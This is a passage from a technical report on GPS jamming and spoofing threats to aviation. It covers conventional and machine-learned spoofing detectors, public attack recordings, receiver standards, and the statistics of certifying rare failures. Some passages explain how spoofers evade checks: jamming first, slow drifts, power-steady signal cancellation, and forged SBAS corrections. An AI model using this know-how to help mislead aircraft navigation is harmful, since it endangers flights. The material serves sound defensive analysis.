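Investigators have therefore established that the crew lost GPS and changed their plans because of it, but not that the jamming caused or contributed to the crash. *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, goes further and calls this apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports that the investigators will not name a cause until their final report in 2027.

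In September 2026, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, published *Aviation Cybersecurity*, a broader review of radio threats to aviation. It found that the FAA had identified jamming and spoofing as threats but had not finished assessing the risks or how to reduce them. The FAA's security documents were out of date, and it had no defined way to monitor and detect all such threats in real time. GAO made nine recommendations, which also cover cooperation with other bodies and the security of text messages to aircraft. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine on the FAA's behalf.

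### Power, peak shape and direction

Aircraft systems already compare readings from some of their sensors, but Murphy says that manufacturers designed these checks for signal failures and that the checks' effectiveness against spoofing is "unquantified". Engineers have several other ways to detect a false signal, each based on something hard for an attacker to copy.

The simplest quantity to monitor is received power. Satellite signals are weaker than the receiver's own background noise, so the total power at the antenna is normally steady. An automatic gain control adjusts the amplifier to keep the signal level constant for the digital circuits. When a jammer raises the power, the gain drops sharply, and the receiver can use that drop as an alarm.

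A careful spoofer is harder to detect by measuring received power. In a band 2 megahertz wide, a typical GPS signal has about a fiftieth of the power of the noise. If the noise power is 1, ten true signals bring the total to 1.2. Ten false signals, each twice as strong as a true one, add another 0.4, which raises the total by only a third, to 1.6. A threshold low enough to detect that rise would also respond to harmless changes in the radio environment. Power alone also can't show whether the extra energy comes from a jammer, a spoofer or both.

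Another method is to check the shape of the correlation peak. To time a signal, the receiver slides a stored copy of the satellite's code along the incoming one and measures how well they match. For the basic GPS code, the match forms a triangular peak that extends about 300 metres either side of the correct distance. A false signal adds its own peak, which distorts the combined shape while the two overlap. WAAS uses a similar check to find faulty satellites.

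A false signal distorts the receiver's correlation peak while it overlaps the true one, but reflections from the aircraft or the ground distort the peak as well. Once the true and false peaks are about 600 metres apart, they no longer overlap, and the receiver may be tracking a clean peak from the false signal. An attacker can avoid the overlap by jamming the receiver first, so that it loses the true signals and finds the false ones when it searches again.

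Direction of arrival is harder to fake. True signals come from all over the sky, while those from a single transmitter come from one point. A receiver with two or more antenna elements can measure the small difference in each signal's arrival between them. If the signals from ten supposed satellites all show the same difference, they are almost certainly false. An attacker would need several transmitters in different places to defeat this check. RTCA's *Summary of the One Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (2025) lists that arrangement as possible, but says the most common spoofer has one transmitting antenna.

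The same kind of antenna can also reduce its sensitivity in the attacker's direction, which helps against jamming. Its main drawback for aircraft is that this can alter the measurements from true satellites. Murphy identifies protecting integrity while the antenna adapts as a major issue for the new standards. American export controls also slowed the work. In October 2024 the FAA said it could not support the work until the government lifted the controls, and by July 2025 the government had removed these antennas from some of the restricted lists, according to IATA, IBAC and IFATCA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)* (2025).

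### Comparison with inertial data

An inertial system can show that the aircraft did not move as the satellite signals imply. *Mitigating GPS Spoofing Threats with Honeywell GPS-Aided Inertial Systems* (2025) describes a detector that works this way, the Inertial Spoofing Monitor. It runs in Honeywell's AH-2000, a compact unit that combines inertial sensors with GPS.

Unlike RAIM, the unit uses inertial data to predict each pseudorange and compares the prediction with the measurement. It then leaves out one satellite at a time, as RAIM does to find a faulty one. If every subset still contains an unreasonable difference, measurements from at least two satellites must be wrong, and the unit raises a spoofing alarm. It then stops using GPS and continues on inertial data alone until it no longer detects spoofing.

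Honeywell tested the monitor in simulation, following a procedure in RTCA's standard for such systems. The simulated aircraft flew straight and level for at least an hour, lost GPS for 1 to 10 seconds, and then received false signals for between five minutes and an hour. Honeywell repeated this at 380 places in the northern hemisphere, with random starting times. The false path differed from the true one in one of three ways:

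| Type of false path | Size tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in position | 0.3 nautical miles (556 m) or more | Met the 99% requirement |
| Sudden change in speed | 50 m/s, or 15 km after five minutes | Met the 99% requirement |
| Period of false acceleration | Large accelerations of varying duration | 93% success, below the requirement |

For the third type, the result depended on how long the acceleration lasted. Honeywell got 99.6% with the most favourable duration, but the standard requires a claim to hold for the least favourable.

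A false path that departs slowly from the true one is hard to detect. Inertial sensors drift, so small differences between the inertial and satellite positions are expected to grow with time, and the unit normally corrects its inertial position in response. An attacker can therefore gradually pull the combined position away from the true one. Honeywell found that the monitor caught some speed changes below 50 metres per second, depending on their size, direction and timing.

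These thresholds are large compared with what an approach requires. A jump of 556 metres equals the horizontal alert limit for a non-precision approach and is 14 times the limit for LPV. A 99% success rate allows one miss in a hundred, while RAIM may miss only one in a thousand, even though satellite faults are rare. The results also depend on Honeywell's model of the sensor errors. A long attack causes trouble even after the monitor detects it, because the inertial position eventually drifts too far to use.

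### Authentication and false corrections

Cryptography can prove where data came from. Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, adds to the navigation message a short code that only someone with a secret key could calculate. The system publishes the key a little later so that the receiver can check the code. By then the key is useless to a forger, provided the receiver's clock is accurate enough to show that the message arrived before the key was published.

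OSNMA protects the contents of the message but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to measure distance. An attacker can record genuine signals and replay them, or pick them up with one antenna and retransmit them from another. The data pass the check, but the receiver computes a false position. RTCA lists record-and-replay devices and retransmitters among its four basic types of spoofer.

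SBAS corrections have no such protection yet, and they are easier to forge than the satellite signals. Inside GNSS explains that an attacker needs to imitate only one signal and does not have to overpower any signal. The false corrections can shift the position without changing the apparent speed or acceleration, so comparing those with inertial data does not reveal the attack.

The message format allows large errors because it dates from when the US government deliberately degraded GPS. On the older frequency, L1, corrections can put about 650 metres of error into a pseudorange. The attacker can also declare some satellites unusable and choose the error bounds for the rest, which forces the receiver to rely on satellites in a poor geometry. According to calculations in Inside GNSS, the position error could reach 32 kilometres on L1 and 6 kilometres on the newer L5 frequency, with protection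 levels still small enough for an approach.

The article proposes a simple check in which the receiver compares each GPS satellite's orbit and clock correction with the median, and rejects the whole SBAS signal if two or more differ by an implausible amount. If only one does, and its correction exceeds 30 metres, the receiver drops that satellite. False alerts should be rare, because genuine corrections stay well below the threshold. The check would cut the worst position error to between 300 and 1,500 metres on L1 and between 150 and 750 metres on L5. Even 150 metres far exceeds the 40-metre limit for an LPV approach, and the check does not cover false ionospheric corrections. Comparing the SBAS position with one from ARAIM would detect smaller errors but needs more computing.

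Stronger protection is some years off. ICAO's *Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)* gives expected dates of November 2027 for finishing validation of the SBAS authentication standards, 2029 for applying the OSNMA standards, and 2032 to 2035 for the first operational use of dual-frequency, multi-constellation receivers.

### What the receiver standards require

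SC-159 at RTCA and WG-62 at EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, jointly write the standards for these receivers. In October 2024, the two committees acknowledged that most of the existing standard did not address spoofing. A 2023 version for dual-frequency receivers includes requirements on jamming and spoofing, but only so that manufacturers can try them out. Authorities do not plan to approve equipment against that version.

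The next version, DO-401A in America and ED-259B in Europe, should be the first usable for approval. Murphy expected the final review in December 2026 and publication in early 2027. According to Berz, the new version will require better resistance to jamming and spoofing, the ability to recover afterwards, and an indicator of interference on each frequency band. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, collected flight data at an outdoor interference trial in 2024 to help specify the interference alarm. A separate indicator for spoofing was still under development in September 2026.

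The committees are also writing an appendix on testing receivers against spoofing. At the 2024 meeting they planned a set of demanding scenarios and a "Spoofing Resiliency Grade" based on how well a receiver handles them. Recovery would probably be mandatory, while detection and mitigation would be graded. They estimated the work would take at least 2,000 person-days and probably two and a half years, and they asked for military help because most of what they knew about spoofers came from public sources.

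In their view, a receiver that passes should withstand most present and future spoofers. That is a much weaker claim than the one-in-ten-million figure for satellite faults. The committees had also not yet decided on a minimum acceptable grade.

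## How learned detectors work and what tests report

A careful attacker can often get past any one conventional check, but keeping every measured quantity normal at once is harder. Learned detectors therefore combine several measurements.

### From signal to alarm

Nabi et al. (2024), in *Leveraging machine learning for the detection of structured interference in Global Navigation*, built a detector simple enough to follow in full. It is meant to catch a spoofer that reads the unpredictable bits of an authenticated message as they arrive and rebroadcasts them almost immediately. This attack could defeat a service like Galileo's OSNMA.

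The receiver compares the incoming signal with three copies of the satellite's code, one slightly early, one on time and one slightly late. This gives three power readings, E, P and L, 500 times a second. The software rescales each reading to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then calculates a score by a method called logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁E + w₂P + w₃L

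Training adjusts the four weights, w₀ to w₃, to bring the score close to 1 for spoofed readings and close to 0 for clean ones. The score is 0.5 when z is 0 and 0.95 when z is 3. The alarm threshold is commonly 0.5.

Other models replace the weighted sum with something more flexible. LightGBM, a widely used program, adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A neural network passes the readings through several layers of weighted sums. The steps before and after the model stay much the same.

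A detector's input can come from any stage of the receiver. Marata, Jaramillo-Civill and colleagues (2025) compare the options in *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management*. Raw radio samples can reveal interference early and may carry traces of imperfections in the attacker's transmitter, but they don't show which satellites' signals are false. Correlator outputs let the detector assess each satellite's signal separately. Gain control reveals strong interference better than weak spoofing. Residuals and clock jumps are available only after the receiver calculates a position, which adds delay.

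Whatever the source, the raw numbers may need reworking before a model can use them. A pseudorange is more than 20 million metres, while the change that gives away an attack may be a few metres. Zelinka, Kost and Hrúz (2025), in *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection*, therefore use the second difference of each pseudorange ρ:

x = ρₖ − 2ρₖ₋₁ + ρₖ₋₂

This removes the distance and any steady change in it, leaving roughly the acceleration. If false signals suddenly add 300 metres to a pseudorange, x is about +300 at that measurement and −300 at the next. A logarithm then compresses the values, turning 300 into 5.7 and 1 into 0.7, so that the network can respond to both. However, a false path that drifts away at a constant speed affects x only when the drift starts and stops, apart from any change in the noise.

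A single score may cover only a few thousandths of a second, so a designer can require several high scores in a row before alerting the crew. Suppose a model gives a false alert in 1% of clean one-second readings and detects an attack in 90% of spoofed ones. If the readings are independent, the probability of three false alerts in a row is one in a million. The chance of detecting an attack in its first three seconds falls to 73%, and those three seconds are half the time-to-alert for a precision approach. But successive readings are rarely independent, because a reflection that causes a false alert in one second will probably still be there in the next. In the worst case, requiring three high scores in a row leaves the false alert rate at 1%.

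### Combining weak clues

Suppose an attack shifts a reading by 2 standard deviations. A test with a threshold of 3 standard deviations detects it only 16% of the time. If five independent readings each shift by 2, their sum divided by √5 still has a standard deviation of 1 but shifts by 4.5. A test on this combined value with the same threshold has the same false alert rate but detects the attack 93% of the time.

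An engineer could add up five readings without training a model. Training becomes useful when the readings are correlated, when some are more informative than others, or when one matters only in combination with another. In those cases, a computer can use data to estimate a rule for combining the readings that an engineer would struggle to derive.

Some combinations of measurements follow from physics. *The Texas Spoofing Test Battery*, by Humphreys, Bhatti and colleagues, describes a set of recorded attacks known as TEXBAT. In one, the false signals had ten times the power of the true ones and raised the total power in the receiver's band by 8 decibels, a factor of about six. A power monitor would detect that easily. In another, the false signals were only slightly stronger than the true ones and raised the total power by 2.3 decibels, or 70%. Because two signals of similar strength alternately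 reinforce and cancel each other, the measured signal strength also swung by 10 decibels. Reflections can cause such swings too but would not be expected to raise the total power, so the swings and the rise together are much better evidence of spoofing than either alone.

This reasoning is harder to apply when the receiver is moving. In the TEXBAT attacks on a car, the signs of spoofing could easily be mistaken for the natural variation of a signal received among buildings. No simple formula describes the reflections from every building or wing, so a model fitted to recordings may detect spoofing better than a fixed threshold, if the recordings contain enough of those reflections.

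Aircraft movements cause a similar problem. Interference lowers the signal strength of all satellites by about the same amount, whereas a banking helicopter turns its antenna away from some satellites and towards others. Ivanov, Wilson and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Towards Simple Machine Learning Baselines for GNSS RFI Detection*, give their model the aircraft's heading, roll, pitch and speed along with the signal strengths, so that it has the information to distinguish a turn from jamming.

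### Learning attacks or learning normal signals

Nabi et al.'s detector is a supervised classifier, trained on labeled examples. Such a classifier can pick up slight signs of the attacks it was trained on, but attackers keep changing their methods, as Panda and Guo (2025) point out in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing in Reinforcement Learning Based UAV*.

The alternative is an anomaly detector, which learns only what normal signals look like and flags departures from them. The simplest version stores the smallest and largest value of each reading on normal flights and warns when a new value falls outside that range. Ivanov and colleagues treat this as the baseline that any more advanced method should beat.

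A more elaborate version uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. After training only on clean signals, it usually reconstructs clean signals well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the reconstruction error can serve as the score. The designer can set the threshold without any examples of attacks.

But unusual signals are not always hostile. A new antenna or an ionospheric storm could set off an anomaly detector, and a good attack may not look unusual at all. Humphreys, in *TEXBAT Data Sets 7 and 8*, describes one that keeps the signal strength perfectly steady while the spoofer takes over. If the true signal has amplitude A, and the false signal is out of step with it by an angle θ, the spoofer gives the false signal an amplitude of −2A cos θ. The square of the combined amplitude is then

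A² + 2A(−2A cos θ) cos θ + (−2A cos θ)² = A²

The two added terms cancel at every angle, so the receiver measures a constant A even as θ goes from 90 to 180 degrees over 20 seconds and the false signal grows from zero to twice the true amplitude. A detector that had learned only normal signal strengths would give no warning. It would need other information, such as the half-cycle shift in the phase of the combined signal. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) cites an earlier attempt to generalise to new data that reached only 44% accuracy on this recording.

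Designers can also combine unsupervised and supervised learning. In a project for ESA, Bensch, Mittmann and colleagues (*Secure PNT with Sensor Fusion and Machine Learning*, 2023) first trained an autoencoder, without labels, to compress correlator outputs into features. They then trained a supervised classifier on those features, and the classifier raises the alarm.

### The public recordings

Researchers can collect clean signals with any antenna, but recordings of sophisticated attacks are scarce. When Humphreys and colleagues began work on the TEXBAT recordings, nobody sold equipment that could align false signals closely with true ones, and such equipment was hard to build. Many groups have therefore relied on the same few recordings. More than 130 users had downloaded TEXBAT by September 2014.

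TEXBAT contains eight attacks, six published in 2012 and two in 2015. Each lasts seven or eight minutes, including well over a minute of clean signal at the start. The Texas team made two clean recordings, one with a rooftop antenna and one with a car in Austin, then added false signals from its own spoofer. Six attacks use the rooftop recording. A study that used all of TEXBAT would have less than an hour of attack data. The attacks all target the basic civil GPS signal, and none of the data was recorded on an aircraft.

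Humphreys and colleagues suggested that a civil receiver could be certified as spoof-resistant if it withstood or detected every attack in TEXBAT, or a later version of it. That standard may be reasonable for a mass-market receiver, but TEXBAT's eight attacks provide little evidence for certifying an aircraft safety system.

The Oak Ridge Spoofing and Interference Test Battery (OAKBAT) repeats the key settings of the first six TEXBAT attacks with different equipment. Albright, Powers and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Tool for Furthering GNSS Security Research* that this lets researchers check whether a result depends on the equipment used to make the recordings. A detector could score well on TEXBAT by recognising some quirk of the Texas spoofer. OAKBAT also has Galileo recordings, but because it copies TEXBAT attacks, it adds less variety than expected for its size.

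Newer collections are also small. The Finnish institute FGI offers four scenarios, all with a stationary receiver, and three more from a 2023 field trial in Norway, two with spoofing and one with jamming. Tampere University's *Tuni2025 Datasets for GNSS* (2025) has nine laboratory scenarios, some without an attack.

A study can have many samples but little variety. Seven minutes of signal at 500 readings a second gives 210,000 readings, but they all come from one antenna in one place during one attack.

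### What the studies found

The table compares four of the detectors above with one for use on the ground. *Leveraging Open Data and Machine Learning to Minimize the Risks of Aviation* (de Moura, Garcia and Legg) used the ADS-B position broadcasts of passing aircraft to look for jamming near Guarulhos, Brazil's busiest airport. Some of the percentages are calculated from other figures in the studies.

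| Study | Test data | What the test and training data shared | Detected | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nabi et al. | TEXBAT replay attack on a rooftop antenna | The same recording | 91.9% of spoofed readings | None |
| Bensch and colleagues | Car recordings with simulated attacks | The car, receiver, area and attack simulator | All spoofed signals | Some, no rate given |
| Zelinka and colleagues | 1,000 simulated sequences of landing aircraft | The simulator | 99.5% of spoofed time steps | 0.06% of clean time steps |
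| de Moura and colleagues | Broadcasts from real aircraft | The airport and the days | 86% of jammed cells | About 6% of clean cells |
| Ivanov and colleagues | 7,888 real helicopter flights | The country and the labelling method, but not the individual helicopters | 38% of flights with interference | 1.9% of normal flights |

None of the five gives a detection delay in seconds, although a crew on a precision approach needs a warning within six.

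Nabi et al. shuffled the readings from the recording, divided them into six parts, and tested the model on each part after training it on the other five. The readings are 2 milliseconds apart, and about 97% of those in each test part have an immediate neighbour in the training data, so the model hardly had to generalise. Nabi et al. also ran it on the clean rooftop recording and got no false alerts, but the attack recording, on which it was trained, starts with the same 110 seconds of clean signal. The model missed 8.1% of the spoofed readings, which amounts to 25 of the 310 seconds of spoofing. This figure is hard to interpret because misses scattered singly would do little harm, while a continuous 25-second gap would be serious.

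Zelinka and colleagues trained their networks on far more varied data, using 67,000 simulated sequences. The simulated landings could be anywhere on Earth and from any direction. Each attack lasted 100 to 568 seconds and moved the false path by 300 to 1,000 metres. At each training step, the network received the same measurements with and without the attack, which made it easier to isolate the attack's effect. The best network processed all the satellites together and weighted each earlier measurement by its relevance.

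The reported error rates are 0.05% for false alarms and 0.11% for missed detections. These add up to the total error of 0.16%, so they must be shares of all the time steps. Spoofed steps made up 22% of the total, so the network missed 0.5% of them. That could mean it took about 1.7 seconds to detect a typical attack and then missed nothing, or that it detected 199 attacks instantly and missed the 200th completely. Both would produce the same score, although the first would be excellent for an aircraft and the second could be disastrous.

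Most of the errors came from attacks that moved the position gradually. Their total error was 0.31%, compared with 0.03% for attacks that began with a sudden jump. To make a gradual attack, the simulated spoofer has to estimate the aircraft's position and the noise in its signals, and its mistakes help the detector. The results therefore depend on how skilled the simulated spoofer is. Zelinka and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs investigation outside simulation.

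Bensch and colleagues used real satellite signals recorded in a car near Munich, but added the attacks by computer. Each driving recording covered three laps of one route, so that they could train and test on separate laps. In each attack they showed, the detector marked the start accurately and identified every spoofed signal throughout. It also rejected three genuine Galileo signals between two attacks. A commercial receiver accepted a false time but resisted two attacks on its position, although it seldom gave a position. The comparison is encouraging, but the same simulator produced the attacks for both training and testing.

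In the Guarulhos study, De Moura and colleagues divided the airspace into cells a quarter of a degree across and used LightGBM to classify each one as jammed or normal over a short period. The best version also used statistics from up to eight neighbouring cells, such as the average altitude of the traffic and how often positions jumped. The data were split at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so a test cell could lie next to a training cell whose neighbour statistics already included the test cell's measurements. The model may have partly learned what traffic around Guarulhos looked like on two days in 2024. A service like this could help controllers find a jammer, but a crew could not use it to decide whether to trust the position on their display.

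The Swiss helicopter study had the most realistic test. Ivanov and colleagues trained LightGBM on 34,482 flights by 17 helicopters and tested it on flights by three others. Its inputs for each flight were ten simple statistics per reading, such as the mean and maximum.

LightGBM classified 91% of the 7,888 test flights correctly. A rule that called every flight normal would have been right 87.8% of the time, because only 964 flights had the label "potential interference". LightGBM found about 370 of those 964 (38%) and raised some 130 false alerts. Seven more complex models, most of them deep neural networks, found only 20% to 29%. Ivanov and colleagues argue that researchers have adopted complicated models without checking them against simple ones, and these results support that argument, at least for this kind of data.

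These scores mostly measure agreement with an earlier rule-based method, which supplied the labels for all flights except two in live jamming trials. Each label covers a whole flight, about 28 minutes on average. A brief episode of interference may barely change a flight's average signal strength, which could explain some of the misses. The model also classifies a flight only after it has landed.

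The study with the most independent test data has by far the lowest detection rate. The comparison is imperfect because weak interference in real flights may be harder to find than the attacks in the other studies, but it is still a good reason not to expect the 99.5% from simulated landings to hold in real ones.

### From research to aircraft equipment

None of these five detectors ran aboard an aircraft in flight, and none was part of certified equipment. A certified product could contain a learned detector whose design is unpublished, but these studies provide no evidence of one.

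*Sp-ATM* (Kadletz, Ober and Eschbacher, 2020), from another ESA project, analyses the hazards of spoofing in each phase of flight and derives three targets that an aircraft's detector might need to meet. The detector should give at most one false alarm in 100,000 hours, detect an attack within six seconds, and miss at most one attack in 100 to one in 100,000, depending on the type of attack. The targets are set per attack and per hour of flight, so they cannot be compared directly with scores per reading.

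Kadletz and colleagues chose a weighted combination of conventional checks, partly because a simple design should be easier to certify. They tested it on a simulated Airbus A320 at Vienna against two attacks, one from a drone following the aircraft at about 250 metres and the other from a transmitter near the approach path. The system detected both attacks 2.3 seconds after the false signals appeared, before those signals had moved the calculated position.

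## What test data can prove about rare errors

Most detection studies report the share of samples that a model classifies correctly, but aviation sets its limits per hour, per approach or per 15 seconds. Some high scores look poor when converted to these units.

### From accuracy to alerts per hour

Suppose a detector makes one decision a second and is right on 99.9% of clean samples. It makes 3,600 decisions an hour, so it gives 3.6 false alerts an hour. The continuity limit for an approach is 8 interruptions per million 15-second periods, or about 0.0019 an hour. The detector's false alerts are therefore about 1,900 times the limit, even if no part of the limit is reserved for equipment failures.

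Published detectors are in the same range. *Meta-Learning Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting for GNSS Spoofing Detection* lists an earlier neural network as about 98% accurate. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) describes a detector for self-driving cars that wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean samples in an external data set. Zelinka and colleagues' best network wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean time steps in simulated landings. In the table, each detector is assumed to make one decision a second, and the earlier neural network is assumed to be as accurate on clean samples as it is overall.

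| Detector | Right on clean samples | False alerts per hour | Multiple of the continuity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier neural network | 98% | 72 | 37,500 |
| Detector for self-driving cars | 98.69% | 47 | 24,600 |
| The example above | 99.9% | 3.6 | 1,900 |
| Zelinka and colleagues | 99.94% | 2.2 | 1,100 |
| A detector exactly at the limit | 99.99995% | 0.0019 | 1 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because false alerts tend to come in bursts and a burst interrupts an approach only once. If all the false alerts of the 99.9% detector came in 36-second bursts, there would be one burst every ten hours, which is still about 50 times the limit.

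Deciding more often makes the requirement per decision stricter. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the general formula. If each decision fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is close to np when np is small. Nabi et al.'s detector takes 500 readings a second, or 7,500 in 15 seconds. If each reading could raise an alarm independently, the detector could afford only one false alert in about 940 million clean readings.

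### What a perfect test record proves

The best result a test can produce is no failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np). This chance is 5% when np is 3.0. A detector with a failure probability above 3/n would therefore fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests, and statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit.

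The table applies this rule to some of the targets in earlier sections.

| Claim | Trials needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| Misses at most 1 attack in 100 | 300 attacks |
| Misses at most 1 attack in 1,000 | 3,000 attacks |
| Misses at most 1 attack in 100,000 | 300,000 attacks |
| At most 1 false alarm in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours, or 34 years |
| At most 2 dangerous errors in 10 million approaches | 15 million approaches |
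| At most 1 dangerous error in 10 million hours | 30 million hours, or 3,400 years |

At two and a half minutes each, 15 million approaches would take 71 years of continuous flying. A detector that exactly met the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing the test by completing them all without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, a detector would need a true failure rate about 28 times lower than the limit.

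A large fleet could collect the approaches faster. A thousand aircraft each landing five times a day would make 15 million approaches in about eight years. But most of those approaches would involve no attack, so they would provide evidence only about false alerts. Checking whether the detector missed any of the few attacks would also require an independent record of the aircraft's true position.

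### How many trials are in a recording

Seven minutes of TEXBAT signal contain 210,000 readings, but these are not independent trials. A detector that recognises the false signal at one moment will probably still recognise it two milliseconds later, so the second success adds almost no evidence. Getting every reading right therefore doesn't show that a detector's error rate is below about 1 in 70,000, as it would if the readings were independent.

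Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If every pair of m readings has a correlation of ρ, the readings are worth roughly

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 210,000 readings are worth about 100, and making the recording longer hardly helps because the number can never exceed 1/ρ.

For missed detections, it makes more sense to count attacks, and TEXBAT has eight. With so few trials, the exact 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is slightly lower than 3/n. If a detector caught all eight attacks, the test would show only that it misses at most about 31% of attacks. Even this assumes that one team's eight attacks are a random sample of those that aircraft will meet.

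Counting samples and counting spoofing events can give very different results, as the detector for self-driving cars shows. On the external data set, it gave a spoofed sample a higher score than a clean one about 99% of the time. But it raises an alarm only when suspicious scores persist, and it missed one of the four spoofing events under that rule. With so few events, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from 0.6% to 81%.

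For false alerts, the number of independent trials depends on how quickly conditions change. The WG-C Advanced RAIM Technical Subgroup applies the 15-second continuity figure to a whole 150-second approach, because the errors are correlated over time. If a clean recording gave one independent trial every 150 seconds, an hour would contain 24 trials instead of 3,600. If an unusual antenna or a disturbed ionosphere affects the whole hour, even 24 overstates the number of independent trials.

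### When a monitor carries only part of the risk

It may seem unreasonable to require a learned detector to prove a risk of one in ten million by itself, since RAIM doesn't have to. Satellite faults are rare enough that RAIM is allowed to miss one in a thousand. Supporting that figure for a learned detector of the same faults could take about 3,000 independent trials, which is feasible. RTCA's draft test for ARAIM receivers already works this way, by putting a fault into every simulated hour.

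The argument is sound, and for satellite faults it could justify a learned monitor, as long as the trials use the most dangerous size and direction of fault. Applying it to spoofing requires a probability of attack. If every missed attack caused a dangerous error, the risk per approach would be

P_attack × P_miss

and the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁷. The amount of testing then depends on how common attacks are:

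| Share of approaches under attack | Permitted miss rate | Attacks to test, all without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 18 | 1 in 280,000 | 830,000 |
| All | 1 in 5 million | 15 million |

The middle row uses the share of Boeing flights with recorded position errors, which is only a rough guide. The last row matters most for safety because it applies to a crew landing near an active spoofer.

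Not every missed attack would be dangerous. If other systems caught 99 of every 100 attacks that the detector missed, the number in the last row would fall to 150,000 attacks. But that catch rate would need its own evidence, and an attacker would try to defeat those systems too.

The rate of attacks is also unstable, as shifts in spoofing around the Black Sea and Kaliningrad showed in 2024, so past counts don't give a reliable value for P_attack.

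The miss rate is just as unstable, because it depends on which attacks people choose to make. Suppose a detector catches every attack except one unusual kind, which makes up 1 in 3,000 of the attacks that the testers draw from. Its true miss rate on the testers' mixture is 0.03%. A test with 3,000 random attacks has a 37% chance of including none of the kind it misses, so the detector could easily pass with a perfect record. If an attacker then found the weakness and used only that kind of attack, the same detector's miss rate would be 100%, even though the original test was honest.

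An attacker doesn't have to be very inventive to adapt to a detector. Panda and Guo study "drift-evasive" attacks on drones, which conventional detectors based on the drone's observations fail to identify. By contrast, improving RAIM's ability to detect the usual satellite clock failure doesn't cause the clock to fail in a different way.

### Testing software in general

Computer scientists faced the same problem with ordinary software long before anyone proposed learned detectors for aircraft. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The mean time between failures would be about 10 billion hours, so testing one copy of the system would take over a million years on average to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

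They also examined whether developers could shorten the test by extrapolating from bugs already fixed. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed the first six bugs. A straight line through the logarithms of those figures suggested that removing 23 bugs would be enough. At ten inputs a second, however, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

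Developers of learned detectors do something similar when they add a missed attack to the training data and retrain. The new model will probably catch that attack, but training can change every weight, so it may miss others that the old model caught. Littlewood and Strigini warn in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that even an ordinary bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that the repaired program needs another long run without failures before people can be confident in it.

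Combining several detectors could make errors much rarer, but tests cannot show that the detectors fail independently. Joint failures could be too rare to observe and still common enough to break the requirement. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program that vote, each with a failure probability of one in a million per execution. If the failures are independent, two versions fail together about 3 times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, the system's risk is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Without independence, it could be as high as 1 in 100. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so a failure of one version makes a failure of another more likely. Two learned detectors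 trained on the same few spoofing recordings would probably have this problem too.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how much confidence a failure-free test should give. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure. The chance of getting through another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion failure-free hours of observation first. Someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only 1,000 must already believe the system meets that requirement before the test begins. That belief needs a scientific basis, and a good development record is not enough. Even if ten products developed with the same method have all met their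 requirement, the formula for predicting a new product's success gives only an 11 in 12 chance.

Their example of an alarm system is directly relevant to spoofing detectors. Replacing an alarm is fairly easy to assess if the new one behaves almost identically to the old one. Otherwise, the assessor also has to work out how missed alarms, false alarms and the operators' training combine to affect the overall risk.

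In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) explain that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available. They reject some readers' interpretation of the 1993 paper, that no one can ever demonstrate a probability below about 1 in 10,000. Fast computers, they add, have made very long simulated tests feasible. A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time would get through 15 million approaches in 26 days. The main doubts would then be whether the simulator is realistic and whether its results are judged correctly. Fifteen million simulated spoofing attacks would be good evidence about the kinds of attack the simulator produces.

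These arguments also apply to RAIM's software. Nobody can show by testing that its code has no rare bugs, which is why aviation relies on design assurance levels. But RAIM's missed detection rate follows from its equations and error model, so correct code gives a known rate. Even if a learned detector's code is flawless, its developers can find out how often it misses attacks only by testing it.

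### Bounds from training data

Since attack recordings are scarce, developers would like to use the training data as evidence too. They can't apply the 3/n rule to it, because training selects a model for doing well on those examples. A generalisation bound accounts for this selection and gives an upper limit on the model's errors on new data.

A simple version follows from the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. Suppose training can choose among N different models and finds one that makes no errors on n independent examples. Any particular model with a true error rate above ε has a chance of at most e^(−nε) of getting them all right. The chance that at least one bad model does so is therefore at most N × e^(−nε). Setting this to 5% gives

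ε = (ln N + 3) / n

If there is only one model, chosen in advance, ln N is zero and the limit is again 3/n.

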